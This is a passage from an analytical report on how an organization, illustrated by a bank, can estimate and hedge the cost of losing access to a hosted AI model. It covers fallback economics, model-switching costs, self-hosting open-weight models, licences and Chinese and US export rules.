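| Another provider's model | Helps unless both share the failed supplier or the second is overloaded | Helps unless the same order covers both |
| Self-run model, already running | Helps if it is outside the failed cloud | Helps, except against a ban on using that model |
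| Manual process | Helps for hours or days | Helps only while staff can keep it up |
| Insurance for supplier failures | May pay after 8 to 12 hours | Probably does not pay, because nothing has failed |

Another provider's model and a self-run model are the strongest defences against both outages and revocations. Still, a backup's success during an outage is weak evidence that it would work during a revocation, which can last much longer. Lawyers who can read loan agreements by hand for 18 hours may not manage it for 19 days, and a weaker model that handles one day's urgent contracts may leave a growing backlog of difficult ones.

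## Estimating what a cut-off would cost

An organization can estimate its own loss from a revocation in four steps. It lists the workflows that call a model, grades each one by what would happen without the model, estimates the cost of moving it to another model, and compares its options in dollars per year. The main difficulty is estimating the inputs, though researchers measured several of them in 2025 and 2026.

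### Listing and grading the workflows

The list has to cover software the bank bought as well as software it wrote. Forrester's *Total Recall*, the research firm's response to the June order, advises companies to record every workflow whose code names a single model, and to ask vendors which models their products use and whether they have tested a fallback. The bank can find most of its own cases by searching its code. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied public software projects that moved off a retired model and found that 94% of the changes were edits to source code, because developers had written the model's name into it.

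The bank should also note where each workflow's users are. Everest Group's *Why frontier AI model restrictions challenge global operating models* gives the example of a bank with financial-crime teams in India, Poland and the Philippines. An order based on nationality could lock out the Polish team while the American parent company kept its access.

The grades record what happens after an hour, a day and a month. The bank's might look like this:

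| Workflow | After an hour | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | A queue forms | Staff leave other work to answer customers | The bank has hired temporary staff |
| Loan review | Nothing | Lawyers read the urgent contracts | Borrowers go to other lenders |
| Reports on suspicious payments | Nothing | Investigators fall behind | The bank misses legal deadlines |
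| Coding agents | Engineers do something else | Some work slips | Projects planned around the agents stall |

The bank can't get the last column by multiplying the middle one by 30. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to work without the models for four days. They put tasks off, accepted worse writing, and in one case rearranged their schedule or worked overtime. Few people could keep that up for a month. Participants also tended to underestimate how long a task would take without the model, so the bank would learn more from a trial day with the model switched off than from asking its staff.

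A trial may also show that the loss is small. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT cut off a whole country, and *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of its effect on Italian programmers on GitHub. Over a short period, the researchers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of code, although the programmers closed fewer reported issues. Models do far more programming now than in 2023, so the same ban would probably cause a larger loss today.

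### The loss formula

The estimate needs seven quantities. The example values describe a large workflow, one to which the model adds about $14.6 million a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value the model adds per day, beyond what the workflow would produce without it | $40,000 |
| *r* | Expected number of cut-offs per year | 0.2, or one in five years |
| *D* | Days until the workflow is back to normal | 30 |
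| *S* | Emergency switching cost, the cost of moving to another model in a hurry | $300,000 |
| *U* | Yearly upkeep of a tested fallback | $150,000 |
| *t* | Days until the fallback takes over | 1 |
| *g* | Share of *V* lost on a weaker model | 0.15 |

An organization with one supplier and no fallback loses *V* on each of *D* days and also pays *S*. That comes to $1.5 million per cut-off, and the expected cost per year is

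$$r\,(VD + S) = 0.2 \times (1{,}200{,}000 + 300{,}000) = 300{,}000$$

An organization with a tested fallback loses everything for *t* days and then only a share *g* until day *D*. That comes to $214,000 per cut-off. It also pays *U* every year, whether or not anyone cuts it off:

$$U + r\,[\,Vt + gV(D-t)\,] = 150{,}000 + 0.2 \times (40{,}000 + 174{,}000) = 192{,}800$$

An organization that uses only a self-run model loses a share *g* of the value every day:

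$$365\,gV = 365 \times 0.15 \times 40{,}000 = 2{,}190{,}000$$

That is $2.19 million a year before the organization has paid for any hardware.

When access is cut off, an organization with no fallback also has to decide whether to pay *S* to migrate. Migrating is worth it only if it restores the workflow at least *S*/*V* days (7.5 in the example) before access would have returned. Customers who lost Fable 5 could not make that comparison because nobody could tell them when the order would end.

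### Where the options break even

Each cut-off costs $1,286,000 less with the fallback than without it. In symbols, the saving is (1 − *g*)*V*(*D* − *t*) + *S*, so the fallback pays for itself when

$$r > \frac{U}{(1-g)\,V(D-t) + S} = \frac{150{,}000}{1{,}286{,}000} \approx 0.12$$

That is about one cut-off every eight and a half years. Full avoidance beats the fallback only if 365*gV for the self-run model is below $192,800, meaning that model loses less than about 1.3% of the value.

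The break-even rate moves when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | No fallback, per year | Tested fallback, per year | Fallback pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $192,800 | 0.12 |
| Fallback loses 30% of value | $300,000 | $227,600 | 0.13 |
| Model adds only $10,000 a day | $120,000 | $160,700 | 0.27 |
| Access returns after 19 days and nobody migrates | $152,000 | $179,600 | 0.25 |
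| Building the fallback costs $300,000, spread over five years | $300,000 | $252,800 | 0.16 |
| 30% chance that the same order removes the fallback | $300,000 | $270,000 | 0.17 |

Doubling the quality loss barely weakens the case for a fallback, because the organization expects to use it for about six days a year on average. The same loss would ruin the case for a self-run model, which the organization would use every day. An organization choosing a fallback can therefore settle for a mediocre model that it has tested, but one that wants to avoid dependence altogether needs a model almost as good as the one it gives up.

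The case for doing nothing is stronger in the other rows than in the original example. For a cut-off as long as the one in June, which customers waited out, the fallback would have to be needed about once every four years to justify its cost.

The last row uses a probability *q* that one order takes both models:

$$U + r\,[\,(1-q) \times 214{,}000 + q \times 1{,}500{,}000\,]$$

At *q* = 0.3 this is about $270,000, and above roughly *q* = 0.42 the fallback costs more than having none. If the organization also had to spend $300,000 on building it, the total at *q* = 0.3 would be about $330,000, already more than the cost of having no fallback. *q* should be close to zero if the provider itself decides to revoke access, and higher if a government orders it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of who may use their most advanced systems.

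These figures are averages, and any one organization's costs will differ from them. At *r* = 0.2, if cut-offs arrive at random, the chance of getting through five years without one is about 37%. The organization would then have spent $750,000 maintaining a fallback it never used. If it were cut off without a fallback, it might have to find $1.5 million in a single quarter. A company that could not absorb that bill has reason to pay for a fallback even if the cut-off rate is below break-even, just as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected loss.

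### What switching costs

Kim's study is the largest measurement of how organizations move between models. It matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub, made between 2024 and 2026, to model retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median number of lines of code added was 6 for projects that only sent prompts to a model, 63 for those with agents or tools, 155 for those that retrieved documents for the model, and 693 for those that had adapted a model with their own training examples. This last group added the most because an adapted version was useless once the underlying model was retired.

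These figures are probably a lower bound on the work a revocation would require. Of the projects that named their new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and most took the successor that their existing provider recommended. Line counts also leave out the work of checking the new model's answers, and only 11% of the changes added anything resembling a test.

The study also suggests that *D* is easy to underestimate. An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late, even though most of the providers had given at least two months' notice. Two human coders judged that only 40% of the late changes repaired something broken in production, and public projects include many that nobody depends on, so a bank losing $40,000 a day would move faster. But in about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the failure. One application that identified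 dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. When a failure is hidden like this, a workflow can lose value for weeks before anyone notices.

Company accounts suggest that most of *S* goes on finding and fixing a small number of errors. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product for company databases that had to change models twice because OpenAI retired the ones it was using. The old prompts passed 100% of Tursio's tests on the original model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting them raised the GPT-4.1 pass rate to 100%. The failures included invented column names and answers in a format that Tursio's software could not read.

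Verint, which makes customer-service software, had an easier time with a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that it replaced Claude 3 Haiku mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They estimate that the replacement gave correct answers 6 to 10 percentage points more often than Haiku. On one candidate model, the original prompt did about as well as versions that people or software had rewritten for that model. The effort went into choosing a model. Verint ruled out many on privacy, licensing, cost or location, dropped two more because they could not keep to the required output format, and had three people grade 146 answers by hand to calibrate its automatic scoring. If its access were revoked, the bank would have to do all of this while the workflow was down.

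Automation is reducing some of the work of switching models. On a task with 128,000 labelled examples, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that software matched experts' prompts with 97% less manual rewriting, though output formats still needed work for each provider. An organization without labelled examples could not use the method in the same way. Engineers who rely on an AI coding assistant may also lose it in the same cut-off that forces the switch. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes credited such an assistant.

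### How much value another model loses

For some work, *g* is close to zero. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test built from business cases, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. Both are closed models, so this does not show how much worse a self-run model would do. Fable 5's 95% confidence interval, 86.4% to 89.5%, is wider than the 1.3% threshold for full avoidance, so the bank would need a very large test of its own to know which side of the threshold it was on.

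An average can also hide the errors that matter most. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Average scores rose on all three tests between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, yet the newer model did reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions. If a new model misreads the contracts for the largest loans, an average *g* would badly understate the loss. Some of the drops in score were superficial. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were ignored.

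Retuning prompts can recover part of the initial drop, so that part belongs in *S* and not in *g*. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned a prompt for GPT-5 that solved 99.4% of a set of short programming exercises. On the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, the same prompt solved 68.7%, and a prompt tuned for Llama solved 79.5%. Retuning therefore recovered about 11 of the 31 points lost, and the other 20 reflected the weaker model. Both models are now old, but the bank could split its own results the same way. Other tests found smaller effects. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a prompt tuned for a different one lowered its accuracy on a language-reasoning test by an average of 1.4%.

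An agent depends on its prompt and on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and instructions and manages its steps. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) found that a harness tuned for one model cut another model's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 percentage points, and in *VERSE* (2026) the gains from tuning averaged close to zero once the model changed. By contrast, *MemoHarness* (2026) found that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six of the other models tried, by about 10 points on average. *VERSE* offers an explanation that could account for the difference. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in commands, still help after a switch, while fixes for one model's quirks do not. A software team that keeps the two kinds of fixes separate in its code will have less to redo when it changes models.

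A cut-off can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) compared ways of handing a coding task from one model to another partway through. When the small Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 65.6% of tasks if it received the full record of Opus's work and 60.9% if it received only the edited files. Haiku working alone solved 54.6%. A bank that stores its agents' records on its own machines would therefore lose less. When access returns, starting over works better than continuing from the smaller model's record. Opus solved 79.2% of tasks when it started over and 69.2% when it continued from Haiku's record, and starting over was cheaper even after paying for Haiku's discarded work. Starting over also worked better with a pair of GPT models, but it cost more.

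Researchers at the British bank NatWest tested the effect of switching chatbot models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026). Changing the model for the last reply of a conversation changed success at following instructions by −8 to +13 points, depending on the pair of models. The researchers suggest replaying past conversations through the candidate model, which would give a company its own estimate of *g* for a switch at that point in a conversation.

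### Staff who are out of practice

The formula treats *V*, the gap between working with the model and working without it, as fixed. But *V* grows if staff get worse at working without the model.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. A larger repeat of the experiment, which fixed a flaw in how the first one excluded participants, found a smaller gap of 71% compared with 77%. The loss was mostly among people who had asked the AI for answers, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to forget how fractions work, so the results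 probably reflect missed practice and less effort.

The best-known workplace evidence is weaker than it looks. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study in which experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

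Even a modest decline in unaided work would raise *V*. Suppose a workflow produces $100,000 a day with the model and $60,000 without it, which gives the example's *V* of $40,000. If unaided work got worse by 8%, as in the repeat experiment, *V* would rise to about $45,000. If it got worse by 23%, as in the first, *V* would be about $54,000. The experiments involved fractions rather than loan contracts, so these figures show only how sensitive *V* is to such a decline.

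Singh and colleagues model a firm that can keep staff involved in work that AI does better, giving up output now so that staff are a more useful fallback later. In the example, a given day has only about a 1.6% chance of falling within a cut-off, which is a weak reason to do much work manually. The case is stronger if the bank also counts outages and the contracts that the model misreads.

### Where the sum misleads

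Almost nothing is known about *r*. If the June 2026 order counts as one event in the four years since ChatGPT's release, and such orders come at random and at a steady rate, a 90% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.01 to 1.2 a year. That is roughly a factor of ten on either side of the break-even rate of 0.12. Provider decisions and sanctions have also caused cut-offs, but mostly for customers with unusual owners or competitors. The bank can ask whether it believes a cut-off is likelier than once in eight and a half years, since it gains little from arguing over whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.2. The evidence on *D* is hardly better, because past losses of service have lasted anywhere from days to years.

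Adding up the losses from the bank's forty workflows separately also understates the total, because all forty would need the same engineers at once. If each workflow is like the one in the example and takes 30 days to migrate, and the engineers can handle ten at a time, the last ten would be finished after 120 days and the average workflow after 75. The average loss per workflow would then be $3.3 million instead of $1.5 million.

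Some losses should be left out of the formula. If the model was catching fraudulent payments, the bank may never recover the money lost during the cut-off. A borrower who went to another lender in week three probably won't return, and a daily *V* does not include the years of lost business. If the bank misses a legal deadline for reporting suspicious payments, it cannot justify this to its regulator by saying that a fallback would have cost more than the expected fine. For a workflow like that, the grade in the first table is enough to show that the bank needs some way to keep it running, human or machine, whatever the value of *r*.

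## What it takes to run a model yourself

An organization can bring a model under its own control by degrees, and each step changes who can interrupt it.

| Arrangement | Who can still interrupt it | What the customer has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct service from the provider | The provider, its suppliers and its government | Its own prompts and records |
| The same model through a cloud reseller | All of those, plus the reseller | Its own prompts and records |
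| Closed weights installed on the customer's premises | The provider, by ending the licence, and its government, by refusing an export licence | A copy it may no longer have the right to run |
| Open weights served by another company | The host and its government, and sometimes the model's developer through the licence | The choice of another host or its own copy |
| Open weights on the organization's own hardware | Nobody remotely, though a government can forbid the use | The model, for as long as the hardware works |

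A provider may agree to install closed weights on a customer's machines, usually because the customer cannot send its data elsewhere. The bank would then have a copy on its own premises, but the provider could end the licence or decline to renew it. Export rules may also apply. In October 2026 China proposed controls on powerful AI models, which would cover installing unpublished models on machines abroad, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large enough to fall under the rules, and because it is closed, the exemption for published technology would not cover it.

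An organization that moves open weights from one host to another can keep most of its prompts and tests. If it runs the weights itself, it no longer depends on a host, but it has to buy or rent the hardware and keep it working.

### Fitting a model into memory

AI models run on *accelerators*, chips that do many calculations at once. An accelerator works fast only on weights held in its own memory, so the size of the weights determines the smallest machine that can run the model. If a model has $P$ parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes $b$ bits, the weights need

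$$\text{bytes} = P \times \frac{b}{8}$$

Developers often store each model parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding parameters to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot reduced that loss in its largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, by applying the rounding during training.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | Smallest practical set-up |
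|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One accelerator |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 520 GB | Eight accelerators with 80 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Eight accelerators with 288 GB each |

The figures for K2.6 come from Local AI Master, a guide for people who run models themselves, and they agree with the formula. Eight 80 GB accelerators hold 640 GB, which leaves about 120 GB for the text the model is working on. More simultaneous users and longer documents take up more of that space.

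For K3 the formula gives 1,400 GB, but the download is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026). The format adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, and Moonshot left some parts of the model at higher precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page, lists as compatible a Dell server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, whose total memory of about 2,300 GB is enough to hold the weights. Thunder Compute, which rents out accelerators, says that no single machine can hold K3. A server with eight of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips, at 192 GB each, would fall just short.

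Moonshot nevertheless recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The reason is speed. K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means most of its weights are divided into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4% of the total. All 896 must still stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

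Each expert therefore handles, on average, one token in 56. If only a few people are using the model, most of the memory the bank pays for sits idle at any moment. With thousands of simultaneous requests, each expert has a steady queue of tokens, and a large cluster can spread the experts out and process their queues in parallel.

An organization that can tolerate slow answers needs much less hardware. InfoQ (2025) reports that an engineer ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers at 15 tokens per second. An answer of about 3,500 tokens took four minutes. At that speed, the two machines could write about 370 such answers a day, or fewer once the time to read the contracts is included. That might be enough for the bank's urgent loans, but the machines could not run a chatbot.

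### When owning becomes cheaper

Hosted models cost money only when someone uses them, while a self-run model costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. Owning becomes cheaper above a certain *use rate*, the share of its full capacity that a system delivers on average over the year. If $N$ accelerators cost $h$ dollars an hour each, staff cost $W$ a year, a host charges $p$ dollars per million tokens, and the cluster can process $T$ tokens a second, the break-even use rate is

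$$u = \frac{8{,}760\,N h + W}{31.5\,p\,T}$$

The numerator is the cluster's yearly cost. The denominator is what a host would charge for a full year's output, where 31.5 is the number of seconds in a year, in millions.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to SemiAnalysis. If a loan agreement and its instructions take up 50,000 tokens and the answer takes up about 5,600, including the model's reasoning, then 90% of the tokens are input and the average price is $4.20 per million. Reviewing one contract costs about 23 cents.

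The other inputs are assumptions, which an organization should replace with its own quotes. Take 64 accelerators at $5 an hour, four engineers at $250,000 a year each, and 1,000 tokens per second from each accelerator. The engineers install updates, repair failures, test new versions and share the night shifts, and four people is few for cover around the clock. The cluster costs about $2.8 million a year and the staff $1 million:

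$$u = \frac{2{,}803{,}200 + 1{,}000{,}000}{31.5 \times 4.20 \times 64{,}000} \approx 0.45$$

| Change to the example | Owning K3 is cheaper above a use rate of |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Each accelerator processes 2,000 tokens a second | 22% |
| Each accelerator processes 500 tokens a second | 90% |
| Accelerators cost $3 an hour | 32% |
| Another host charges half Moonshot's price | 90% |

Most organizations cannot get near a use rate of 45%. Office hours make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a cluster that was full during those hours and idle otherwise would have a use rate of 24%. A host serves customers in different time zones and fills the quiet hours with jobs that can wait. At 45%, the cluster would also review more than 16 million contracts a year, which is more than most organizations have. A bank with 100,000 contracts would pay a host about $23,000 to review them, compared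 with $3.8 million to run its own cluster.

Agents resend a long record at every step. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, which lowers the hosted price, but the bank's own machines could also skip most of the repeated work.

Running the smaller K2.6 would cost the bank less in total, but the case for doing so is even weaker. Eight older accelerators at $3 an hour each cost $210,000 a year, and two engineers add $500,000. At 1,000 tokens per second each, the accelerators could process about 252 billion tokens a year if they ran nonstop, at a cost of $2.82 per million, or $0.83 without the engineers. Menlo's average price for open models is lower, at $0.13, but it covers many small models, and a host would probably charge more for K2.6. Even if a host charged as much for K2.6 as Moonshot does for K3, the bank would have to use 67% of the accelerators'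 capacity to break even.

A model the size of Qwen3-32B needs one accelerator, which costs about $26,000 a year. The accelerator would have to process 6,400 tokens a second around the clock to match the average price per token that hosts charge for open models. Verint, which moved 5.3 million chats a month mainly to Qwen3-32B, has steady volume that could come close. But if each chat takes 2,000 tokens, a host charging the average price would bill about $1,400 a month, less than the roughly $2,200 a month for the accelerator alone.

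Organizations with very large, steady loads, or with accelerators they have already paid for, can still save money by running models themselves. Everyone else would pay extra for independence. The example workflow in the loss formula had an expected loss of $300,000 a year without a fallback. About thirteen such workflows would have to share the K3 cluster before it cost less than having no fallback, even if K3 did the work just as well.

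### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether K3 would do the work as well depends heavily on the work. When it came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, ranked it third among all models, and the index from Vals AI ranked it second, as Lawfare reported. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. Its description page gathers scores from both testers and from the tests' own leaderboards:

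| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.3 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| CorpFin v2 (credit agreements) | 71.6 | 66.1 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Harvey Lab-AA (legal work) | 94.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 31.3 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 56.3 | 53.8 |

The other open-weight model in the table is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also supplied its DeepSWE score. K3 matched the best closed model at reading credit agreements, so the bank might lose almost nothing by switching its loan reviews to K3. On legal research, K3 scored about 11% lower than Fable 5. Full avoidance was worthwhile in the loss formula only if the self-run model lost less than about 1.3% of the value, so K3 could meet that threshold for one of the bank's workflows and miss it for another.

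Some of Fable 5's scores understate the model's ability because its safety classifiers sent part of the work to an older model. In one coding test, this happened on 35% of the tasks. Customers would get the same substitution, so the comparison is still fair for the service they would receive.

The gap between the models is wider on long multi-step tasks than on single questions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test on a simulated company network, in which K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so customers would see a smaller difference.

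*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on hacking skills at four to seven months. The July scores suggest a shorter lag on business tasks, since K3 came within a few points of Fable 5 and its weights appeared seven weeks after that model. Leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power has left China roughly two years behind the United States, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The scores don't support a gap that long between released models, though two years may be closer to the truth for models that American companies have not released.

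Since July, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released the GPT-6 family. Over the same period, Moonshot followed its open model K3 with K3.1 Pro, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, and Amazon released the open model Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, and K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo's 20-point gap is much wider than K3's on DeepSWE in July, but Ergo is not the strongest open model, so its gap is weak evidence about the leading open models.

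For planning, it is reasonable to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about half a year, with a shorter lag for reading and summarizing documents and a longer one for long agent tasks. An organization that avoids closed models would have roughly what its competitors had six months earlier. If loan review worked well on the closed models of June 2026, an open model can probably do it by December. A software team whose agents in December finish tasks that no model could finish in June would lose much more by using open models.

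### Why organizations use open weights

Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens US enterprises used in Menlo's 2026 survey, including tokens from open models that someone else hosts. It is harder to count the firms that use them, because many can't say which of their models are open-weight, according to VentureBeat.

Cost is the best-documented reason. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes developers around the world turning to Chinese models because they are cheaper.

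Privacy and control matter more to firms with sensitive data. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), an industry letter, lists control over data and freedom from a single provider as reasons companies want open weights. Some signatories sell computing power, so they earn money when customers run models themselves. Verint's choice is better evidence because the company was choosing for itself, and privacy was one of its reasons for ruling out candidates.

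Fear of revocation is clearest in how sellers advertise their models. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US order against Anthropic, and promoted it as a model without borders that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" for its Fugu Ultra. Lawfare interprets all three as responses to the order, although Z.ai must have finished its model before the order was issued.

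These motives lead to different set-ups. A firm that wants cheap tokens will rent an open model from a host, as the calculations above suggest it should, and will probably never download the weights. A firm that cares about privacy may run a small model on its own servers and keep using Claude for hard tasks. Neither has necessarily prepared for a revocation, so a high share of open-weight usage does not mean that the same share of work could continue after one.

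### Licences that change between versions

A model's licence limits what someone with a copy may legally do with it. The most permissive licence in common use is the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and hosting as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under this licence, and DeepSeek did the same with V4-Pro.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products. Willison notes that the K3 licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected puts the threshold at $20 million in yearly revenue, which almost every cloud company exceeds.

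Under this clause, the bank can still run K3 for its own loan reviews, but its choice of hosts is limited because Moonshot can decide which cloud companies may sell the model and on what terms. A customer that uses K3 through a host therefore depends more on the developer than one that uses GLM-5.2 through a host, even though anyone can download both models.

Developers have a commercial reason to tighten licences. According to the developer site BestHub, Chinese cloud companies undercut the developers' own services by selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. BestHub reports that the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 allows free use only for certain purposes, including coding on one's own machines, personal projects and academic research. Under those terms, the bank's engineers could use the model to write software, but the bank would need legal advice before using it in a customer-service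 chatbot.

A new licence applies only to the new model. The bank should keep a dated copy of the licence with each set of weights it downloads, so that it can prove later which terms it accepted.

### The next version

A downloaded model can quickly fall behind newer ones even if it still works. GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 on DeepSWE, and K3, whose weights came out about six weeks later, scored 67.3. If developers stopped publishing weights, an organization committed to open models would keep the models it had while its competitors' hosted models improved.

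In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included a ban on public release. The story appears in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, a model would need an export licence if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Models trained on data that China classes as important would need a licence at any size, and those trained on core national data could not leave the country.

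K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the current versions of these three models. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would control the transfer of the underlying technology but not access to the running service, which is the opposite of the American approach in June.

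New open releases would go through a simplified procedure in which approval is close to automatic. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed an interim registration by 22 October and published their models. The report was meant to calm foreign customers, but the two releases support its account. Still, the draft adds a step at which officials could refuse approval. A single decision could make approval less automatic, and customers abroad would learn of the change when a model failed to appear.

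Analysts disagree about how likely that is. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Cheung and Wang had predicted in August that China would settle on tiers, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. They say Beijing would want to keep the lower tiers open because published weights give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for and help compensate for China's shortage of computing power. A piece in Tech Policy Press questions whether Beijing would restrict open models for fear that dissidents would use them against the Communist Party, since the authorities already control who can reach a Chinese audience online. Hacking and biological weapons are therefore more plausible reasons for a clampdown, and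 they would apply to the strongest models first.

Beijing has been willing to act against AI companies that try to leave China. The maker of Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was independent again, as 荣 recounts.

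American rules could also slow Chinese releases. CNAS (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to computing on 16 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. If that happened, the half-year gap would grow without any change in Chinese policy.

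### Bans on use, and the hardware itself

In July there were reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open weights. Lawfare reported that a source close to the administration had told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had lobbied for a ban. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and the technology companies behind the July letter publicly supported open weights.

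Cheung and Wang say American law has no tool for regulating weights that are already public. A government can still forbid the use of a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and if the bank ignored a similar rule about K3, its auditors and regulators would notice. CNAS gives arguments that would support such a rule: Chinese developers train on smuggled chips, copy American models, and displace American open-source developers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore say that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

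An organization running its own model also depends on whoever makes and maintains the accelerators. Most of the best ones are American designs, and the United States requires licences to export them to China and some other countries. A company there may be unable to buy the hardware for K3. Elsewhere, an export order could stop new purchases and replacement parts, but the machines already installed would keep running until their chips wore out. If the bank rented its accelerators, it could lose them sooner, because the owner could end the rental, and the bank would then need another supplier with 64 available.

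A Lawfare article compares China's open weights to the telecoms equipment it once supplied cheaply to developing countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival supplier that was also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The article argues that weights are likewise of little use without the infrastructure around them. The comparison applies well to a government that takes Chinese models, clouds and chips together. It applies less well to the bank, because several free serving programs can run K3 on American hardware, and the bank could replace K3 with another open model on the same machines.

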